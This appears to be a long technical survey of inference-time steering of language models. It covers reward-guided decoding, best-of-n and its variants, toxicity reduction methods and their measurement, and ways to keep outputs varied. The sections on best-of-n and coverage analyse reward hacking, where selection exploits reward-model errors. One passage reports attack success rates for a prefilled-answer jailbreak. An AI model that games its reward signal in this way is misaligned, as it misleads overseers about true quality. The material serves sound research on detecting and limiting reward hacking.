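Suppose 100 copies of "You are such a" continue with *friend* 40 times, *fool* 30 times, *star* 20 times and *clown* 10 times. At λ = 2, the ideal twists for these words are 7.07, 2.28, 6.75 and 3.56. After resampling, there are on average 54 copies with *friend*, 13 with *fool*, 26 with *star* and 7 with *clown*, which are the proportions that the exact whole-answer rule requires.

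To train the twists, Zhao and colleagues raise ψ on the openings of texts from the target distribution and lower it on openings that the current twists weight too heavily. Poor twists waste samples, but they don't bias the algorithm's estimate of the average φ under the base model, because the last weighting uses the true φ. However, the text that the algorithm returns follows the target only approximately for a finite K.

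Sampling from a precise target has uses beyond making text safer. Zhao and colleagues also sampled undesirable outputs, which developers can use to find a model's weaknesses, and measured how far other methods' outputs were from the target. Their method reduces the number of texts needed for a given accuracy, and the number can be smaller still if ψ also guides which tokens the model proposes.

### Going beyond the base model's own proposals

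All these methods still depend on a language model to propose good continuations. GGRO, a 2026 method by Lin and Zhang, uses the reward model to propose tokens as well as score them. When the base model's entropy passes a threshold, the decoder computes the gradient of the reward, which estimates, for every token in the vocabulary at once, how the score would change if that token were at this position.

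GGRO inserts the token with the most promising estimate, and the base model continues to the next uncertain point. The decoder repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. Because GGRO can insert tokens that the base model would almost never sample, the limit of n times the original probability no longer applies.

Lin and Zhang tested it on the 8-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3.1. The attack in the table supplies the first words of a harmful answer.

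| Method | Attack success | Harmless questions refused | Helpfulness grade | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

The gradient accounts for a little under half of the safety gain. When the base model chose the words at uncertain points instead, attacks succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the full method in the same test. GGRO was barely more helpful than best-of-64 and refused more harmless questions.

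With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO cut the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%, close to the 60.5% with CARDS. Gradients from a large reward model can be noisy. Sampling tokens in proportion to their estimates, instead of taking the one with the highest estimate, often made the text incoherent.

GGRO was slower than best-of-64 on short dialogue answers, taking 252 minutes per 100 answers compared with 201. On MMLU-Pro, where answers are longer, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293.

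### Why the highest score can mislead

Drawing more samples raises the best score, but the highest-scoring answer isn't always the best one. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top answer's lead in score over an ordinary answer is then due to random error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value.

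With random scoring errors of this kind, true quality still rises with n, but half as fast as the score. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are worse among the answers it scores highest.

In a simple case, true quality equals an answer's score percentile, except that the top 1% of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
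| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score percentile | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| True quality | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at n = 10 and then falls while the score keeps rising, which is reward hacking. The KL divergence at that peak is only about 1.4 nats, so a small divergence does not rule out reward hacking.

Lin and Zhang saw the same pattern with real models. As they increased n from 2 to 48, best-of-n's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, but they stopped at eight refinements per segment, and accuracy may fall with more. The decline in best-of-n was limited, and in the main test best-of-64 was still eight points more accurate than the unsteered model.

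### Four patterns

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe when this happens. They convert scores to percentiles and treat true quality as a bounded function of the percentile. They also assume that increasing the method's strength, such as n, shifts probability steadily towards higher scores, which is true of best-of-n. Under these assumptions, they prove that as strength increases, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If quality also changes smoothly at both ends of the score range, its slopes there determine which pattern occurs.

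| Pattern as selection gets stronger | Quality among the lowest-scoring answers | Quality among the highest-scoring answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improves throughout | Rises with score | Rises with score |
| Improves, then declines (reward hacking) | Rises with score | Falls with score |
| Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") | Falls with score | Rises with score |
| Declines throughout | Falls with score | Falls with score |

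Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, but under their conditions that claim applies only to the second pattern. A reward model that still correctly ranks the answers it scores highest doesn't cause reward hacking.

The claim of a single turning point also fails for some quality functions that meet the stated assumptions. Suppose the only good answers lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.5th. Best-of-n returns a good answer 10.5% of the time at n = 1, 12% at n = 2, 5% at n = 10, 24% at n = 100 and under 1% at n = 1,000, so quality rises and falls twice as n increases. Real reward models may rarely behave like this, but a developer who stops at the first decline could miss a better value of n.

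### Softer selection

One remedy is to rely less on the top score, which soft best-of-n does through a parameter λ. At λ = 0 it picks one of the n samples at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the example where the top-scoring 1% of samples are worthless, soft best-of-n with 256 samples and λ = 10 gives a true quality of about 0.8, compared with 0.08 for ordinary best-of-256.

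Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson has only one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and returns the best. The selected answer's percentile u then has density

q(u) = (1 + μu) · exp( μ(u − 1) )

This is very close to a tilt on the percentile. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's. The average number of samples, μ + 1, can be any number above 1, so developers can choose a strength between best-of-1 and best-of-2.

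Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the right setting using a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true-quality scores. It solves for the setting at which a small increase in strength no longer changes average true quality. For soft best-of-n, this happens when score and quality have zero covariance among the selected answers. The calculation happens once and doesn't involve running the language model again.

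Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a reward model they had deliberately corrupted. When the scores were wrong only for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples.

They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which they used as a stand-in for true quality. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In the runs where reward hacking appeared, an ordinary search over settings found ones that kept quality at its peak. Where the small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best choice was not to steer at all.

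HedgeTune requires some data on the true quality of answers, which developers usually lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest substituting scores from a judge model or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every answer. The tuned setting is then only as good as those scores. If the substitute model overrates the same answers as the reward model used for selection, for example because they are long, tuning won't reveal the error.

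### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect reward hacking with coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to good answers. When coverage is poor, best-of-n needs a large n, but a large n also gives the reward model's errors more influence. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers is ε, its average error on the answers that best-of-n selects can reach √n × ε, or 8ε at n = 64.

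They prove that best-of-n can be optimal with the right n, but only if the base model covers good answers well in a strict, worst-case sense. With too large an n, it is vulnerable to reward hacking. Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, gives each answer the weight

w(y) = max( 0, (r(y) − κ) / β )

where β sets the caution and κ is the level at which the weights average to one. Rejection sampling then draws an answer in proportion to its weight. Doubling an answer's lead over κ doubles its weight, whereas under a tilt it would square it, so a few suspiciously high scores can't dominate the choice. For a suitable β, more samples provably don't make the result worse.

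In the example with the worthless top 1%, β = 0.03 gives a true quality of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for best-of-n at its peak. The best β depends on the size of the reward model's errors, and estimating that also requires answers whose true quality someone has checked.

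## Toxicity: how far it falls and what that costs

The drawbacks of steering are easiest to see in detoxification. Most studies follow the RealToxicityPrompts protocol, which samples 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt and scores them with Google's Perspective API. Most also report perplexity, which gives a rough idea of how much fluency was lost as toxicity fell.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

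Deng and Raffel's 2023 method, which reweights the k most likely tokens using a small reward model's scores, is still a strong baseline. They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, then used the same reward model to steer LLaMA. These are their results with k = 20.

| Base model | λ | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.3 |
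| | 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.5 |
| | 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.7 |
| | 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | unsteered | 0.337 | 0.215 | 10.4 |
| | 100 | 0.232 | 0.081 | 12.3 |
| | 500 | 0.133 | 0.019 | 28.6 |

Steering GPT-2 at λ = 100 reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 26% to 0.5% and raised perplexity by about a fifth. Tripling λ raised perplexity by almost another 50%, though there was very little toxicity left to remove.

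LLaMA was harder to steer, and reducing its toxicity probability to 0.019 nearly tripled its perplexity. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because the reward model, a GPT-2, splits text into tokens differently from LLaMA, which may distort the reward scores. Without steering, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was as toxic as the 7-billion-parameter one.

### A boundary inside the model

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, do without a separate reward model. Their method, SASA, reads toxicity from the base model's own hidden states. They ran about 2 million online comments with human toxicity labels through the base model and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. If the toxic and non-toxic states form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the best boundary between them is flat, and a formula gives its direction:

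w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

Here μ₁ is the average state for non-toxic comments, μ₂ the average for toxic ones, and Σ their shared covariance matrix. The boundary's accuracy levelled off at around 500,000 comments.

During decoding, SASA measures how far each candidate token would put the text from the boundary, counting the non-toxic side as positive. A softmax turns these distances into shares that add up to one, and the decoder adds λ times each share to the token's logit. With two candidates at distances of 1 and 0, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so λ = 10 multiplies the odds of the first by about 100. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the probability of the word "even" rose from 4% to 99%.

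They prove that this tilt is the best compromise between the expected share and the KL divergence, using the same argument that justifies tilting by value. But the distance describes only the text so far, and the proof doesn't cover how the sentence will end.

SASA and Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) were compared on a Llama 2 7B model that had no alignment training. The "challenging" prompts are those that reliably drew toxic text from older models.

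| Method | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity, challenging prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.323 | 5.1 | 0.870 | 5.3 |
| RAD, λ = 100 | 0.217 | 5.7 | 0.684 | 5.9 |
| RAD, λ = 500 | 0.143 | 6.4 | 0.481 | 7.3 |
| SASA, λ = 50 | 0.188 | 7.0 | 0.624 | 6.8 |
| SASA, λ = 500 | 0.101 | 7.6 | 0.426 | 7.2 |
| SASA, λ = 500, and a word filter | – | – | 0.178 | 19.7 |

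SASA reached the lowest toxicity, but it did not always offer the best trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. On non-toxic prompts, RAD at λ = 500 beat SASA at λ = 50 on both measures, despite the mismatched vocabulary. On GPT-2 Large, where the vocabularies match, both methods reduced maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts to about 0.44, but RAD's perplexity was 9.3 and SASA's was 13.6.

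The last row adds a ban on 403 words. At λ = 500, the ban cut maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. At λ = 10, where SASA hardly steers, it also lowered maximum toxicity, from 0.83 to 0.52, and raised perplexity from 5.7 to 14.2. Some challenging prompts break off right before an obvious swearword ("automated voices that don't give a"), so a ban leaves only unlikely words. That may be why banning words helped so much more here than in Gehman and colleagues' test.

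SASA's clearest advantage is speed. A run on Llama 2 7B took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD. On GPT-2 Large, the times were 2.1, 2.9 and 5.5 hours. Ko and colleagues ran RAD without the caching that reduces its reward model's computation, so the gap would probably be smaller with caching. On Llama, SASA used slightly more memory than RAD, 17.3 GB compared with 16.7 GB.

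### TRACE: averaging over every continuation

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) accounts for the text still to be generated, which SASA leaves out. Like FUDGE, TRACE weights each token by the chance that the finished text will be non-toxic. It calculates that chance exactly instead of training a classifier to estimate it, but the calculation is for a much simpler model that imitates the base model.

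The imitation is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of 4,096 hidden states, and the state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Weng and colleagues trained it on 10 million texts sampled from the base model. Their toxicity classifier gives every token i a fixed weight w(i) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to estimate the probability that the text is non-toxic.

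Let Fₜ(z) be the expected product of the weights still to come when the model is in state z after token t. Then

Fₜ(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Fₜ₊₁(z′) · Σᵢ P(i | z′) w(i)

F is 1 after the last token. Computing F backwards from there gives the average over every possible continuation without listing them. For each candidate token, the decoder multiplies the weights so far, including the candidate's own, by the average of F over the states the model is likely to be in.

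Suppose there are only two states, a calm one with F = 0.95 and a hostile one with F = 0.30. If *friend* has a weight of 1 and makes the calm state 90% likely, its chance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.89. If *fool* has a weight of 0.7 and makes the calm state only 30% likely, its chance is 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30), or 0.35. With the base probabilities of 0.4 for *friend* and 0.3 for *fool*, the odds of *friend* over *fool* rise from 1.3 to 3.4.

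Like the weights in vocabulary shifting, TRACE's word weights ignore context. They also fitted the toxicity scores far worse than a neural classifier (cross-entropy of 0.386 versus 0.007). In return, adding attributes and decoding are fast. Preparing the hidden Markov model for GPT-2 Large took about 20 hours on one GPU, but each new attribute then takes at most about ten seconds to train. Decoding a single text takes about 1.1 times as long as normal.

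| Base model and method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE, stricter setting | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B, unsteered | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.4 |
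| Gemma 2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.7 |

DPO is the fairest comparison because Weng and colleagues trained and tested the DPO models themselves. TRACE reduced toxicity as much as DPO on GPT-2 and more on Gemma, without changing any weights. DPO's text had lower perplexity but was less varied.

TRACE learned its word weights from Perspective scores and was then evaluated with Perspective, so some of the gain may reflect quirks in Perspective's scoring. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for Gemma suggest a smaller benefit. The unsteered model scored 4.39 out of 5, DPO 4.65 and TRACE 4.69, where higher scores mean less toxic text.

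### What perplexity misses

In these tables, perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the generated text, so lower perplexity means more predictable text, but not necessarily better text. The sampling setting can easily change it. In Deng and Raffel's results at λ = 10, perplexity was 12.5 when sampling from the top 20 tokens and 16.9 when sampling from the top 50, with almost identical toxicity.

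It can also penalise good text. If a prompt is likely to be followed by a swearword, the larger model assigns a low probability to a polite continuation, even if a person would find it natural.

Perplexity figures also can't be compared directly across studies. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 6.6 in Ko and colleagues' results, 11.3 in Deng and Raffel's and 25.6 in Weng and colleagues', all measured with GPT-2 XL. Yet all three list DExperts at 32.4, the figure from its original paper, so DExperts seems to multiply perplexity by about five, three or 1.3, depending on the table. The original paper measured GPT-2 at 25.5, so 1.3 is the right ratio.

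### When the scores get very low

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) examined how such scores relate to human judgments. The study combined three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model: training on filtered text, PPLM, and a filter that draws up to four continuations and keeps the first that a separate classifier labels safe. On non-toxic prompts, the filter alone cut the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05, and all three methods together cut it to 0.01.

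Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. They also noticed almost no loss of quality, with differences of at most 4% in grammar, comprehensibility and consistency. But after strong detoxification, Perspective still scored some continuations above 0.75, and the raters judged most of these harmless. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

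These false alarms arise partly because toxic text is rarer in a steered model's outputs than in the data used to normalise the scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google normalised the scores on a mix of half toxic and half non-toxic text. On that mix, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, the odds for a text with the same score are 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. As steering makes toxic outputs rarer, a high score becomes less reliable as a sign of toxicity.

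So we can learn little from small differences near zero. On GPT-2 Large with non-toxic prompts, the lowest toxicity probability in the same study was 0.008 for SASA and 0.012 for RAD, and there is no reason to think readers would notice the difference.

The 20-token limit also adds noise. Welbl and colleagues point out that it often leaves too little context to judge toxicity, and that it can cut a continuation off mid-word, leaving a fragment such as "ass" that the classifier flags as toxic. Perspective agreed better with human raters on longer samples.

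### Text by and about minority groups

A detoxified model may also get worse at handling language used by some groups. Researchers test for this by measuring the steered model's perplexity on human-written text, rather than another model's perplexity on the steered model's output.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the perplexity of steered GPT-2 on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The paper also compared tweets in African American English with White-aligned versions that said the same things. The African American English tweets had about three times the perplexity of the White-aligned versions without steering, and almost 400 times under the strongest GeDi setting tested.

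Part of the overall rise came from training the steering models on website comments and testing them on tweets. But crowdworkers also saw a gap in the generated text when they compared the steered models' continuations with GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect. The steered models consistently did worse against GPT-2 on African American English prompts than on White-aligned ones. For staying on topic, the workers preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often on the African American English prompts.

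Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and a lot of abuse targets minorities, so words for those groups are overrepresented in toxic comments. A scorer trained on such data learns to penalize both the dialect and those words. RAD's reward model and SASA's boundary come from a dataset of comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, so they may well have inherited some of this bias.

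Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss in models trained on filtered text. The models got worse at predicting text about every group tested, most of all for actresses compared with actors, for Hispanic Americans, and for tweets in African American English. When a filter was applied during decoding instead of training, the loss per token rose by a similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13.

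The even result is less reassuring than it looks. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, Welbl and colleagues prove that it can't raise the loss per token on an n-token text by more than

−ln(ε) / n

A model could almost stop writing about women with little change in its perplexity. If a filter blocks 99% of all texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token, which raises perplexity by at most about 5%.

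Equal toxicity scores for two groups also don't show that the text about them is equally good. When Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts about actors, the toxicity probability was 0.066 for women and 0.031 for men, and SASA brought both to zero. That removes one bias, but the text about women could still be blander or less relevant. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) found that DExperts reduced GPT-2's toxicity more than the other methods it compared, but made the model's social biases worse.

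Later studies mostly examine the classifiers. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it scored a Hindi insult 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Toxicity classifiers also tend to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate, and to miss hatred expressed in neutral words. A decoder that follows such scores will probably block some harmless text and let some abuse through.

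### A measuring instrument that kept changing

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter training data. Google retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers, so the same text can get different scores in different years.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the drift in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, changed 24 places in the ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd. Yang and colleagues had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for their method months earlier, and the same text now scored 23.6%.

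The classifier's drift doesn't affect every method equally. In the original scores, DExperts cut GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.13, a factor of four. In Deng and Raffel's mid-2023 rescoring, the drop was from 0.26 to 0.02, a factor of twelve. The GPT-2 samples may have differed, but most of the change must come from the classifier.

Part of TRACE's case rests on toxicity scores that aren't comparable. Weng and colleagues scored GPT-2 and their own outputs with a recent version of Perspective but copied most rivals' scores from older papers. As a result, PPLM appears to double GPT-2's toxicity probability, from 0.25 to 0.52, although the original study found almost no change. TRACE's 0.026 is far below the old DExperts score of 0.128, but slightly above the rescored 0.021. TRACE still has lower perplexity than DExperts, 27.5 to 32.4.

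Published scores are therefore only safe to compare if they come from the same round of scoring. Comparing an unsteered model's scores across studies is a rough way to check whether Perspective changed. GPT-2 Large scored 0.384 in Deng and Raffel's tests and 0.385 in Weng and colleagues', which suggests that Perspective changed little between the two, at least for that kind of text.

### After Perspective

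Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore outputs with Perspective. Researchers were still relying on it in 2025, for instance in *SGM*, which tests a detoxification method for models that handle images as well as text.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can check a new classifier against these scores, but can't use them to determine how Perspective would have scored a new model's output.

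There are several candidates to replace it, each with a drawback:

- Detoxify is open, but its training data come from Jigsaw's competitions. Its own documentation warns that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label can change, which recreates the old problem.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take the definition of harm as a written prompt. Two studies with different prompts are then measuring different things.

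General chat models used as judges share that last drawback, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the settings and the full prompt. They prefer human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and well-calibrated scores. For steering research, the easiest safeguard is to publish the generated text so that others can score it again.

### From short continuations to chat

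These tests have a model continue someone else's sentence for up to 20 tokens, whereas a chat model answers a user, often at length. Ko and colleagues came closest to testing a modern assistant when they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has alignment training. On the challenging prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.892, not much lower than the 0.974 of Llama 2 without such training. SASA cut the Llama 3.1 figure to 0.171.

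So alignment training had not stopped the model from continuing abusive text, and steering still had plenty of effect. But Ko and colleagues give no perplexity for this model, so the effect on fluency is unknown. Continuing a paragraph full of swearing is also different from insulting a user who asked a question.

The risk of toxicity also depends on the length of the reply. Twenty-five continuations of 20 tokens total 500 tokens, about the length of one long reply. If each 20-token stretch of a reply carried the same independent risk as a test continuation, a toxicity probability of 0.02 would mean that one long reply in 50 contained a toxic passage. Perspective would be poor at finding that passage, because it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words.

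The larger problem is that toxicity is not the same as harm. Perspective scores text for rude or disrespectful language, so it could give a low score to polite instructions for making a bomb and a high score to a refusal that quotes a slur. Ko and colleagues also tested SASA with Llama 2 7B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and it cut the toxicity probability from 0.379 to 0.018. This shows that the answers became more polite, but tests of attack success, such as those for SafeDecoding and GGRO, are needed to show whether they also became less useful to an attacker.

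## Diversity: how steering narrows it and how decoding can widen it

Steering can make a model's text less varied as well as less fluent. Variety can mean a wide vocabulary within one answer, different answers when the same prompt is repeated, or different viewpoints across those answers. A method can increase one of these without increasing the others. For example, a model may use a wide vocabulary in every poem about time but compare time to a river in all of them.

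### Counting words and comparing meanings

The most common measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Over all the answers to one prompt,

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Another kind of measure uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers (a vector e) so that answers with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Embedding diversity is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers.

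The two measures can disagree:

| Replies | Distinct-2 | Embedding diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are such a friend", "What a good pal", "I count you as a mate" | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "You are such a friend", "You are such a fool", "You are such a star" | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each set contains 12 word pairs. In the first set all 12 are different, although the replies mean the same thing. In the second set only 6 are different, but one reply is an insult. The cosines used for the last column are invented. In the first set they are 0.9 for every pair, and in the second they are 0.8 for *friend* and *star* and 0.6 for the other pairs.

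Each measure has its own bias. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that long answers with many unusual words can inflate n-gram counts. Embedding scores need a baseline, because all answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

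Neither measure identifies viewpoints. Three arguments for the same policy can differ in both wording and content while all taking the same side.

### Why steering narrows the output

The effective number of options in a distribution with entropy H is exp(H), the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. In the running example, the base model's distribution after "You are such a" has 3.6 effective options. The tilt with λ = 2 reduces this to 2.8, the value filter to 1.9 and best-of-4 to 1.6. Part of that loss is intended, since the aim was to remove the insults. But best-of-4 also cuts the harmless *star* from 20% to 10%, only because *friend* scores slightly higher.

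A KL divergence doesn't show what kind of variety was lost. Suppose a model has 20 equally likely replies to a political question, ten wordings of the case for a policy and ten of the case against. Removing every reply against the policy gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and so does removing five wordings from each side. Both leave ten equally likely replies, so the effective number of options is also the same, but only the first change eliminates a viewpoint.

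Steering can also add variety. If the base model gives *fool* a probability of 0.97 and *friend* 0.03, a tilt with λ = 2 raises the probability of *friend* to 0.12 and the effective number of words from 1.1 to 1.4.

### Variety in the detoxification studies

Weng and colleagues reported distinct-2 alongside toxicity in their tests of TRACE, which steers by the predicted toxicity of the finished text.

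| Method | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.84 | – |
| DExperts | 0.84 | – |
| PPO | 0.80 | – |
| DPO | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| TRACE | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| TRACE, stricter setting | 0.85 | – |

DPO and TRACE reduced GPT-2's toxicity equally, but only DPO made the wording much more repetitive. The entropy of the continuations also fell only with DPO, to 39.5, compared with 52.1 for GPT-2 and 52.5 for TRACE. If these figures are in nats, DPO left GPT-2 with about 280,000 times fewer effective continuations. Most continuations of ordinary prompts aren't toxic, so a decoder that changes little besides toxicity can preserve most of the variety.

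The effect on content is less clear. A GPT-4 model rated the variety of Gemma's text nearly the same without steering (2.93), with DPO (2.86) and with TRACE (2.94).

Longer texts provide stronger evidence that alignment training narrows content. Peeperkorn and colleagues had five open models write stories from 53 Reddit writing prompts, 50 stories per prompt. The versions trained to follow instructions were less varied than their base models on every measure of wording and meaning. For two OLMo models, whose developers publish the model from each stage of training, DPO caused the largest loss of variety. Yang (2026) adds in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that alignment concentrates probability especially sharply at the start of an answer.

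### Bringing the base model back

If alignment training removes variety, a decoder could recover some of it from the model as it was before that training. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the unaligned and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B on real chat prompts. Ten answers from the unaligned version fell into 8.1 groups with distinct meanings on average, compared with 2.6 for the aligned version. However, the unaligned answers scored only 1.3 for quality on a reward model, while the aligned ones scored 7.6.

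Their method, BACo, switches between the two models within one answer:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At the end of each word, a rule decides which model writes the next word.
3. The answer can end only when the aligned model's top choice is to stop.

The simplest rule uses the base model whenever its top probability is below a threshold γ, and the aligned model otherwise. For example, if the base model's top probability after "You are such a" is 0.4, the base model chooses the next word at γ = 0.5 and the aligned model chooses it at γ = 0.3. Raising γ therefore gives more variety but less polish. Nudging aims for quality, so it does the opposite and uses the aligned model when the base model is unsure.

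Other rules use entropy, or have the aligned model write all function words, such as "and" and "if". The best rule has the aligned model write punctuation and formatting, and applies the probability threshold to everything else.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and paired 11 measures of variety with two of quality. For each pair, they varied the method's setting, plotted the resulting trade-off and calculated the area under the curve, a number from 0 to 1 that they call coverage.

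| Prompts and models | Aligned model at various temperatures | Nudging | BACo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short open-ended requests, Llama 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Real chat prompts, Llama 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Story continuations, Llama 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Short open-ended requests, OLMo 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

BACo had the highest coverage with Llama but not with OLMo. A second measure is the share of the best trade-offs that each method supplied. Averaged over the three Llama tests, the aligned model supplied 39% and BACo 33%, but BACo led on measures of meaning, with 41% against 29%. Wang and colleagues attribute the aligned model's lead on word counts to long, low-quality text at high temperatures.

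Most of the gain evidently comes from mixing in the base model, and the choice of rule for switching between the models matters less. On the short requests, switching at random gave a coverage of 0.45, compared with 0.47 for the best rule and 0.42 for the probability threshold alone. Random switching did worse than the best rule on measures of meaning (0.41 against 0.45). Pairing two aligned models gave a coverage of only 0.01.

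Merging the two models' predictions at every step, instead of switching between them, produced none of the best trade-offs on the same requests. But Peeperkorn and colleagues' conformative decoding, which uses the base model to guide the aligned one, usually made stories more varied without lowering their quality. Whether merging helps may depend on the task or on how the decoder combines the models.

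### What readers noticed, and what it cost

Four expert raters compared BACo with the aligned model.

| | Short requests | Chat prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (1–5), aligned model | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality (1–5), BACo | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| BACo judged more varied | 79% | 64% |
| BACo judged more varied in content | 77% | 58% |
| BACo judged more creative | 80% | 62% |

The quality ratings are surprising because the reward model scored the two sets of answers almost equally, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. The aligned model had scored 7.6 on chat prompts at its ordinary settings, so the raters may have seen answers generated at a higher temperature that damaged its writing. If so, the comparison shows that BACo is a better way to increase variety than raising the temperature, but not that it writes better than the aligned model does at its ordinary settings. The raters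 also agreed only modestly on which answers were more varied.

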